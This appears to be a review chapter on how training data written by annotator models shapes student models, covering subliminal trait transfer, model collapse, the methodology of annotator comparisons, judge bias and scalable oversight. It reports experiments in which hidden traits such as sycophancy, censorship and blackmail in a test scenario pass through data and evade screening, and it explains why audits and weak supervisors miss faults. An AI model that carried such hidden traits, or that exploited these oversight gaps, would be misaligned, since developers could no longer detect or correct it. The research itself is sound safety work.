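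Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number at the start of a reply. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that preserved only these frequencies, and still got 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, though only 5 to 36% in OLMo. When earlier researchers shuffled the numbers in experiments with larger chat models, most of the effect disappeared, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

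On-policy distillation passed a preference for bears from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The teacher's probabilities cover animal names even where the text contains none, which helps explain the transfer. In a related test, leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced it. Tang and Yen also found that scores alone could pass on an annotator's attitude to harm.

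### What screening misses

An annotator's wording may pass a trait to the student whatever the text is about, so a developer who searches the data for signs of the trait may miss it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences hostile to dolphins. The student, a copy of the same model, was trained on the paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins still increased, by about as much as when the sentences were unrelated to animals.

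Some words pass on an annotator's traits much more than others. A token is a *divergence token* if two annotators with different traits would write different next words at that point in the same text. Only about 2% of the tokens in Tang and Yen's science answers were divergence tokens, and many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding them from the training loss reduced the difference in harm avoidance from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of other tokens did not have this effect. A developer can find divergence tokens only by comparing the annotator with a version that lacks the trait, and such a version may not exist. Neither having another model rewrite the answers nor later preference training eliminated the difference.

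Deleting suspicious examples can have very little effect. In Google DeepMind's experiment, 734 of the 10,000 prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the student's doubts about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another annotator's removed the doubts. Conmy found a similar pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario. A student trained on Gemma 4's answers resorted to blackmail in about 26% of attempts, with or without the 844 prompts that involved role-play. When a different model answered those prompts, the rate fell to 8.7%. After deletion, the student has no example of what to do instead and may generalise from the annotator's other answers.

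Replacement works only if the developer already suspects the trait and knows which prompts matter. For the censored Llama student, Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another annotator, and the rate of denial fell from over 30% to about 5%.

The choice of examples can even carry a hidden trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting pairs from an ordinary preference dataset by how much an instruction to be sycophantic strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer. Several student models became more sycophantic when trained on those pairs. The paper also describes a way to detect this by searching for an instruction that makes a model's own preferences match the data. For the selected pairs, the search found instructions that revealed the trait, while for random pairs it almost always found generic ones.

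*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Model collapse over repeated generations

A student may later annotate data for another model, whose output may train a third. If each model learns only from the one before, quality can fall until the models are useless, a process called *model collapse*. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews work by Shumailov and colleagues showing that rare things disappear first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from a thousand texts by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of the first thousand texts mentions the disease, and then no later model can learn about it.

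The loss of variety is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve, by maximum likelihood, to $n$ numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. The average variance after $T$ generations is

$$\sigma_T^2 = \left(1-\frac1n\right)^T\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 numbers per generation, only 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. If 10 of the 100 numbers in every generation come from the original curve, the average variance levels off at about 95% of the original. Those 10 numbers do not contain the errors of earlier generations, so they keep moving the curve back towards the original.

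Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a similar simple setting, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough and that more real data is needed than earlier work implied. Both views fit the bell-curve example, where keeping one real number in each hundred stops the variance from falling, but only at about 66% of its original value.

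Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* also describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Requiring a model to keep improving is a much stricter standard than requiring it not to decline steadily. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a similarly strict standard, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data.

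Developers can also keep their real data and add synthetic data to it, a remedy listed in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). Where a verifier exists, using it to check the synthetic data helps because the verifier, like real data, supplies information that did not come from the previous model. Ordinary annotation pipelines often use one or both of these protections, so the bell-curve example is much harsher than normal practice. But Li and Zou's experiment showed that real data does not always repair the damage. Real data is also becoming harder to identify, because new web text increasingly includes writing by models.

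## Measuring the annotator's effect without being misled

The ideal experiment changes only the annotator. Researchers give every annotator the same prompts, train a separate copy of the same student on each annotator's answers, and test all the copies in the same way. Kim and colleagues designed AgoraBench along these lines because earlier projects had changed the amount of data, the student and the tests along with the annotator.

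Changing only the annotator is hard because annotators differ in how much they write, how often they are right and how much they cost. A researcher who holds one of these fixed lets the others vary.

### Equal examples, equal tokens, equal cost

Suppose annotator A writes 1,000 tokens per answer at $10 per million tokens, and annotator B writes 400 tokens per answer at $2.50 per million. A's data set has 10,000 answers, which come to 10 million tokens and cost $100. The size of B's data set depends on whether the researcher matches the number of answers, the number of tokens or the cost.

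| What the researcher matches | B's answers | B's tokens | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 4 million | $10 |
| Tokens | 25,000 | 10 million | $25 |
| Cost | 100,000 | 40 million | $100 |

Annotator B could easily produce the worse student when the researcher matches the number of examples and the better one when the researcher matches cost. Matching examples shows which annotator's answers teach the student more per example. Matching tokens keeps the amount of training roughly the same. Matching cost shows which annotator gives better value, provided that the researcher also counts the cost of rejected answers. If an answer costs 1 cent from A and 0.1 cents from B, and a verifier accepts 80% of A's answers and 40% of B's, $100 buys 8,000 usable answers from A and 40,000 from B.

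In AgoraBench, GPT-4o's student beat GPT-4o-mini's in all three subjects when each annotator wrote 10,000 new exercises. Kim and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write 50,000, which still cost less than a third as much as GPT-4o's 10,000. The student trained on these 50,000 beat GPT-4o's student in mathematics and instruction following. GPT-4o-mini was therefore the better purchase for those two subjects, but its student had five times as many examples, so the result doesn't show that its exercises were better.

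Researchers disagree about which cost matters. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) matches the number of examples and treats training as the main expense, because one data set can serve many students. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), in which a teacher takes over an agent's task partway through, reports total spending on the teacher separately from the tokens kept for training. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, using the teacher only where the student had failed gave about the same accuracy as using it on any attempt, but cost 30% less and left 36% fewer tokens to train on. Matching only the number of trajectories would have hidden both savings.

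### Family, length and prompt

Comparing a small annotator from one model family with a large one from another reveals little about the effect of size. Xu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student scored 6.5 points higher with Gemma-2-9b's answers than with Llama-3.1-70B's. But replacing the 9-billion-parameter Gemma annotator with the 27-billion one lowered the score by only 1.5 points, and replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama annotator with the 70-billion one raised it by 0.6. Most of the 6.5-point difference must therefore come from other things that Google and Meta did differently.

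Correcting for answer length can change which annotator appears better. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on AlpacaEval 2, the student trained on Qwen2.5-7B's answers had a win rate of 14.3%, and the one trained on Gemma-2-9b's had 13.7%. After the benchmark's correction for length, Gemma's student was ahead, with 16.1% against 13.5%. Xu and colleagues did not correct their Arena-Hard scores for length, so their average over the two benchmarks is only partly corrected.

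The wording of the prompt matters too. When Kim and colleagues had annotators improve existing pairs using a carefully refined prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini had nearly equal PGRs of 5.6% and 5.5%. With a hastily written prompt, their PGRs were 0.2% and 5.4%. A comparison based on a single prompt therefore reflects both how capable each annotator is and how well that prompt suits it.

### Training settings that suit one data set

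Different data sets can need different training settings, so comparing annotators under the same settings can be misleading. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on a web data set and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one learning rate, which sets the size of each update, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher rate.

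They explain this with a single training step. At learning rate $\eta$, the improvement on the test is roughly

$$a\eta - b\eta^2$$

where $a$ measures how well the data point the student in the right direction, and $b$ how quickly large steps overshoot. Suppose data set A has $a=4$ and $b=10$, and B has $a=3$ and $b=6$. At a learning rate of 0.2, A improves the test loss by 0.40 and B by 0.36. At 0.3, A improves it by 0.30 and B by 0.36. A is better if the researcher tunes the rate for each data set, since B never does better than 0.375, but a researcher who tried only 0.3 would choose B.

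The most direct remedy is to put the same effort into tuning for each annotator's data. Comparing data sets at a very low learning rate takes less work. Across 23 data sets, the ranking this produced had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a larger model whose training was fully tuned. But these were pretraining experiments on models with at most 1 billion parameters, so this method may not work for fine-tuning on an annotator's answers.

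### Test questions in the training data

A student trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of every benchmark. An annotator that reproduces test questions could therefore look much better than a stronger one that doesn't.

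A student's score is also a poor measure of the annotator's effect if the student had learned most of the test answers before the annotator wrote anything. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96% of the examples in HumanEval, one of AgoraBench's two coding tests, have leaked into training data. Given a few test examples, some base models reproduced others, including the answers.

*CROP* (2026) used a basic check for leaks, searching its training data for exact copies of test questions and close matches, then reviewing the candidates manually. It found seven exact matches with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and reported scores on a clean subset of 492.

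Searching the training data for overlap with the benchmark can miss a lot. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases and distilled examples can still point to an answer after the original question is removed. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher trained on a benchmark can pass on some of what it learned through unrelated text, even lists of numbers, where a search would find no overlap. New questions, written after the teacher and student have both finished training, are a better safeguard.

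### Too few training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which controls things like the order of the examples, can produce quite different students. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, mostly on traces written by two commercial models. Accuracy did not improve, so they built five more data sets, which did not help either. They then trained one configuration with three different seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from the data.

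If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs each annotator needs is roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point difference takes 11 runs per annotator and a 3.2-point difference takes 40. Their estimate of $\sigma$ comes from only three runs, so these numbers are rough.

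How much scores vary between seeds also depends on what the test measures. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, three students that differed only in their seed scored 74.6%, 76.1% and 74.5% on summary quality, but ranged from 11.8% to 58.1% on labelling the tone of an article.

A confidence interval based on the test questions does not cover variation between random seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), increasing the training data from 2,000 to 2,348 examples made a statistically significant difference with seed 42, but the effect disappeared with three other seeds.

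Testing twenty annotators and reporting the best is a search, and the more candidates a search includes, the more likely it is that luck helped the winner. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) estimates the smallest difference worth believing when each training recipe has one run. It is 0.031 if the researcher chose the comparison in advance, and 0.144 if the comparison is the best result of a search.

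Few developers report repeated runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) examined the documentation of a random sample of 198 popular fine-tuned models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers reported more than one run for only three of them. Of the 110 models with a listed seed, 92 used the seed 42, which is usually the software's default.

Even an average over many runs can hide failures. In one experiment by Choi and colleagues, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, some nearly to chance. They recommend reporting how many runs failed and an upper bound on the failure rate. If none of $n$ runs fails, the 95% upper bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, and it takes 59 successes without a failure to bring the bound below 5%.

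### Judges that favour related students

When a language model grades the students, it may prefer the one whose annotator writes like it does. Li, Sun and colleagues call this *preference leakage* in their 2025 paper of the same name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained base models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged pairs of students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

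For annotators $i$ and $j$, the leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}=\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right)$$

Here $w_{ii}$ is the win rate that judge $i$ gives its own student, and $\bar w_i$ is that student's average win rate across the two judges. If each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

| Annotators that also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
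|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with substantial leakage include Gemini. The score cannot show which judge is biased, because without ties it depends only on how much the two judges disagree. Gemini's preferences may differ from those of the other two, which happen to agree.

Leakage was weaker when the annotator and judge were less closely related. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with closely related judges (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% with older models from the same families. Leakage was also much weaker when the annotators only chose between answers for DPO (5.2%), and weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

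The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The annotators had therefore left traces in the text. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

This casts some doubt on AgoraBench's instruction-following results, because GPT models judged them. Leakage could explain why GPT-4o's student had a higher PGR (46.1%) than Claude-3.5-Sonnet's (40.1%) when the annotators wrote new exercises. But it can't explain why GPT-4 did so badly as an annotator for Xu and colleagues, who also used GPT judges.

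Later work confirms that judges often favour their own family, although most of it tests the families' own models, not students trained on their data. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges both had a bias of 7.6 points towards their own family, and the average for all four families was 6.7. Comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but this difference arose mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

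*CAREBench* (2026) found that much newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were modestly lenient towards their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. Not every judge showed this bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge was harsher on its own.

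The simplest remedy is to use judges unrelated to any of the models being compared, as *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* did with a panel of Google, NVIDIA and Mistral models. Researchers can also correct a judge's bias afterwards. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a GPT-4 judge's mistakes helped GPT-4's students than hurt them. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while paraphrasing the answers did not help. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a correction that limits family, length and position bias together. Position bias needs attention even when the judges are unrelated to the students, because 55% of the verdicts in Awuni and colleagues' experiment changed when the two answers swapped places.

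### When PGR misleads

PGR divides by the gap between the reference model's score and the base model's, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. If the base model scores 20 and the reference 60, one extra point for the student adds 2.5 percentage points to its PGR. If the reference scores 22, the same point adds 50 percentage points. If the reference scores 19, the gap is negative, so a student that improves from 20 to 21 has a PGR of −100%.

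*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* uses a similar ratio, with the teacher as the reference. It divides the student's change from the untrained model's score by the teacher's difference from that score. On labelling how deeply an article covers its subject, the untrained model scored 51.2%, the teacher 48.4% and the student 42.7%. The student did worst, but because both differences are negative (−8.5 and −2.8 points), the ratio is 304% of the gap. The paper therefore reports absolute differences next to every ratio.

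Averaging PGR over several benchmarks can reverse two students' ranking by average score, although PGR preserves their order on any single benchmark where the reference beats the base. Suppose the base and reference models score 20 and 60 on one test, and 50 and 52 on another. Student A scores 40 and 51, so its PGR is 50% on both. Student B scores 44 and 50.5, so its PGR is 60% on the first and 25% on the second. A has the higher average PGR, even though B scores four points higher than A on the first test and only half a point lower on the second.

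A negative PGR in AgoraBench does not prove that training made the student worse under the same conditions, because Kim and colleagues tested the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt and the students without any. They gave the base model examples because it could not do the tasks without them.

### What scores for the data can show

Reward and difficulty scores describe an annotator's text but don't measure what a student learns from it. When annotators improved existing code, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average of 3.66 out of 5 and Llama-3.1-8B's 2.76. Prometheus-2, an open judge model, also preferred GPT-4o's answers. Yet the student trained on Llama's answers did much better than the one trained on GPT-4o's.

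Kim and colleagues state that five combinations of such measures explain 93.4% of the variance in PGR. That figure seems to describe how well the five combinations summarise the measures themselves. The combinations explained only about a third of the variation in PGR.

AgoraBench also provides only weak evidence that problem-solving ability does not strongly predict skill as an annotator. Across its six annotators, the correlation between average problem-solving score and overall PGR is about 0.5. With only six annotators, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 annotators. Using all 54 individual scores does not solve this, because they still come from six annotators and one student.

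### From 2024 annotators to 2026 annotators

AgoraBench's rankings and prices are out of date. None of its annotators was a reasoning model, and five of the six scored between 93% and 97% on GSM8K, so that test could hardly distinguish them even in 2024. Students have changed as well. AgoraBench trained a base model, while *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) uses GPT-OSS-120B to train Qwen3-8B, which can already reason, so unsuitable data can do it more harm.

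The broader warning against choosing an annotator by its benchmark score still holds. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Kimi-K3 was the strongest annotator and produced the weakest student, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Yang, Tao and colleagues' terminal experiments. How an annotator was trained can also matter. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* reports that students did notably better with a teacher trained with reinforcement learning than with one that was only instruction-tuned.

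Some of the newest results, such as those of Jin and colleagues from November 2026, are weak evidence about the annotator's effect because the selection of questions changed along with the annotator. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) is a better example for future comparisons to follow. It checks its main results with a second teacher and a second student, and where it repeats training, it reports the average and spread over three seeds.

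### A minimum reporting standard

A study that claims one annotator is better than another should report at least the following:

1. The exact versions of the annotators, students and judges, with the prompts and sampling settings.
2. The number of answers requested and kept, the tokens used for training, and the full cost of annotation, including rejected answers. The study should say which of these it matched.
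3. The student's score before training, under the same test conditions as afterwards, and absolute scores next to any PGR.
4. The training settings, and how much tuning each annotator's data received.
5. The score of every run, including failures, with at least three seeds per annotator and more when the difference is small.
6. How the judges are related to the annotators and students, the results with the answers in both orders, and the average length of the answers.
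7. The method used to search for test questions in the training data, and scores without any affected questions.
8. Results for a second student, or a clear statement that the claim covers only one.

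## Overseeing annotators more capable than their checkers

All of these comparisons need tests with known answers, and people can write such tests only for work they understand. An annotator that is better than its checkers at mathematics or programming may produce millions of examples that nobody can judge with confidence. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. People have time to read only a small sample of the training data, and they may not recognise the faults in it.

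### What a sample can show

Suppose one item in 1,000 is faulty. A random sample of 1,000 items contains at least one fault with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, and a sample of 3,000 contains one with probability 95%. But the checker also has to recognise the fault. If the fault rate is $d$ and the checker recognises a fault with probability $r$, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ items is

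$$1-(1-dr)^n$$

Epidemiologists use a fuller version of this formula, as in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, where $r$ is the sensitivity of a diagnostic test.

For training data, $r$ can be low. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos, and experts who checked the output caught 44% of them. The table shows how this detection rate would affect an audit when one item in 1,000 is faulty.

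| Chance of recognising a fault | Finds one in 1,000 items | Finds one in 3,000 items | Items needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 44% | 36% | 73% | 6,800 |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 30,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

An audit that finds no faults also supports a weaker conclusion when the checker is imperfect. If a perfect checker passes all $n$ items it examines, the fault rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a rule that *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applies to infections. If the checker recognises only a fraction $r$ of faults, the limit is $3/(rn)$. After 3,000 items pass, a data set of 10 million could contain 10,000 faults if the checker recognises every fault, 23,000 if it recognises 44%, and 100,000 if it recognises 10%.

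False alarms add to the checker's work. The experts in *EduPanel* also rejected 10% of the correct outputs. At that rate, a checker who reads 1,000 items would flag about 100 good ones and, at most, the one bad one. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that vets can usually ignore false alarms because they retest every positive animal until they know its true status, but a checker who lacks the expertise to judge the items has no such second test.

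The formula also treats every fault as equally recognisable. If a checker always recognises half the kinds of fault and never recognises the others, a larger sample will reveal more of the faults it can recognise, but an audit of any size will miss the rest. Tests with planted errors may therefore overestimate how well the checker catches real ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes a model's work look right to human judges, so the errors that remain resemble the ones that people miss.

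Checkers can find more faults in the same time by reading the riskiest items first, as vets do when they test the herds most likely to carry an infection. Suppose one item in 1,000 is faulty, and a quick filter flags 5% of the data, which contains half the faults. One flagged item in 100 is then faulty, so reading 300 flagged items gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one fault as reading 3,000 random ones. However, if the checkers find no faults among the flagged items, this is evidence only about the kinds of fault that the filter can detect.

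### Checkers with help from other models

People who check a model's suggestions may also be too trusting. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency for checkers to save themselves work by reporting fewer errors. Checkers with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate, mostly because they let fewer wrong suggestions stand. However, they also changed more of the suggestions that were right.

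Another model can do some of the checking. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. An annotator's answer that leaves out a necessary condition or warning could be equally hard to catch. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would probably increase as a developer adds more systems.

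It helps if the checking model is stronger than the model it checks. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that thoroughly reviewing a single conversation can require a person to do extensive research, and is often feasible only with AI assistance. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to find failures in conversations with weaker models, and considered them reliable partly because they were more capable than those models. A developer whose annotator is the strongest model available has no stronger model to check it with.

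### Weak annotators and strong students

People who supervise a model more capable than themselves are like weak annotators with a strong student. Weak teachers can help stronger students in pretraining, where training on real text corrects some of the teachers' mistakes, but here the student learns only from the weak labels.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation at OpenAI using base models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure is

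$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student with weak labels}-\text{weak annotator}}{\text{student with correct labels}-\text{weak annotator}}$$

This measure has the same name as AgoraBench's performance gap recovered (PGR), but it measures something different. A score of 0 means that the student is only as good as its annotator, and a score of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. If the annotator scores 60, the student 75 and a student trained on correct labels 90, the PGR is 0.5. In AgoraBench, 0 means that the student is no better than before training, and 1 means that it matches Meta's finished model.

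Students beat their annotators in nearly every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR exceeded 40% when student and annotator were close in size and was near zero with the smallest annotators. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, PGR was usually about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to the supervision developers need, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

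"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that the student can already do many of these tasks, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Larger students copied fewer of the annotator's mistakes, which fits this explanation. But students still copied some, and on the language tasks the performance gap recovered (PGR) would have been 15 percentage points higher if training had stopped at the best point, which can only be identified with the correct labels. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for agreeing with its own confident predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest annotator and the largest student. The added term did not help on every task, and it would be risky where the student is confidently wrong.

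Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The students' pretraining data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, but no one will have produced examples of superhuman work for future models to train on. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's mistakes.

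### How much the weak labels added

A student can have a high PGR under this formula without learning anything from the labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, therefore use the student's score before training as the baseline for measuring recovery. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions for two of their pairs.

| | OLMo2-1B teaching OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B teaching Qwen3-14B |
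|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Student with random weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Student with filtered weak labels | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Student with correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

The OLMo student's PGR under the 2023 formula is 81% before any training and 83% after training on the weak labels. Under Uzunoğlu and colleagues' formula, the weak labels recovered only 12% of what correct labels would have added. Some of the original results may also partly reflect what the student could already do, because Burns and colleagues' largest models could do many of the language tasks almost as well from five correct examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning.

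The filter made most of the difference for the OLMo student. This filter is a small network that uses the annotator's internal activity to estimate how likely each label is to be correct, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on questions with known answers and applied it to other question sets in the same format. It worked much less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Training the filter therefore still requires correct answers to fairly similar questions, which people may not have for work beyond their skill.

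Labels from a weak annotator are more useful when the annotator and student make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained most on tasks where their errors overlapped least with the annotator's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The "weak" annotators were smaller but already fine-tuned for the tasks, and they averaged 79.2%, which was better than the students before training. People who oversee a superhuman model may not have that advantage over it.

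### Why an annotator's accuracy is not enough

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why equally accurate annotators can have very different effects. For a simple linear student, they split the annotator's error into a part the student can represent, $e_\parallel$, and a part it cannot, $e_\perp$. The mean squared errors are then

$$\text{annotator: } \lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2+\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student: } A+\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2$$

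where $A$ is the error that the student would have even with correct labels. The student beats the annotator only if $\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$ is greater than $A$. Suppose the annotator's error is 5 and $A$ is 2. If the student can represent 1 of the 5, its error is 3. If it can represent 4 of the 5, its error is 6, worse than the annotator's.

Neither unlabelled data nor agreement between annotators can establish which case applies, because the same annotations are compatible with different correct answers and annotators may share an error. A few correct labels can establish it. The number needed to choose among annotators depends on how many annotators there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student. Real language models are not linear, but the result suggests that experts may help more by working out a small set of answers very carefully than by skimming a large set of annotations.

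Other theoretical work is less hopeful about weak labels alone. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that neither training on weak labels nor having the strong model refine them reliably recovers the truth. The student's earlier training and the weak labels are both biased, and mixing the two does not generally cancel the biases. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak model must generalise well and its confidence must match its accuracy, and that the student should not train on the weak labels for too long.

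### A PGR of 0.97 and its limits

The highest recent PGR comes from a search by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen annotator with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 4 billion to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

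The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they indirectly used the correct answers to choose their methods. Someone overseeing a superhuman model would not have those answers. A fairer test is whether the methods work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, while the second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect the cause was the simple way they drew preferences from the base model.

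### Trusted models as annotators for their successors

Small steps often work better than large ones, so a developer might use a chain of annotators, each only slightly weaker than its student. The proposal runs roughly as follows:

1. People test a model on work they can judge, audit its annotations, and decide to trust it.
2. The trusted model writes, labels or ranks training data for a somewhat more capable successor.
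3. People and the trusted model check the data, and then test the successor before it annotates anything.
4. If the successor passes, it becomes the trusted annotator for the next model.

Constitutional AI, in which a model took over some of the ranking from people, resembles the second step. The full chain remains mostly a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

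Some experiments support taking small steps. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the annotator and the final student, and PGR rose, especially for the largest students. This brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in predicting people's preferences. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that using each trained student as the next annotator, with filtered labels, worked better than going directly from the weakest model to the strongest.

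A chain also gives people several chances to stop, and at each step the checker is close in ability to the model it checks. Critique can also take little compute. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o needed fewer than half as many tokens to check solutions as to write its own. With a good critique, a person knows where to look and is more likely to recognise a fault. If a critique raised the chance of recognising a fault from 10% to 44%, the audit in the earlier table would need 6,800 items instead of 30,000.

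### Shared errors, unseen traits and drift

Checks add less protection when the checkers make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss 30% of faults, the share that both miss is 9% when their mistakes are independent and 30% when they have the same blind spots. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The overlap was far from complete in Litvak's results, where pooling the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. In a chain, however, each checker has trained its successor, which probably makes their mistakes more alike than those of unrelated models.

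Successive versions of a model may share a starting point, which makes subliminal learning more likely. The checks in a chain therefore have to cover the successor's behaviour as well as its training data.

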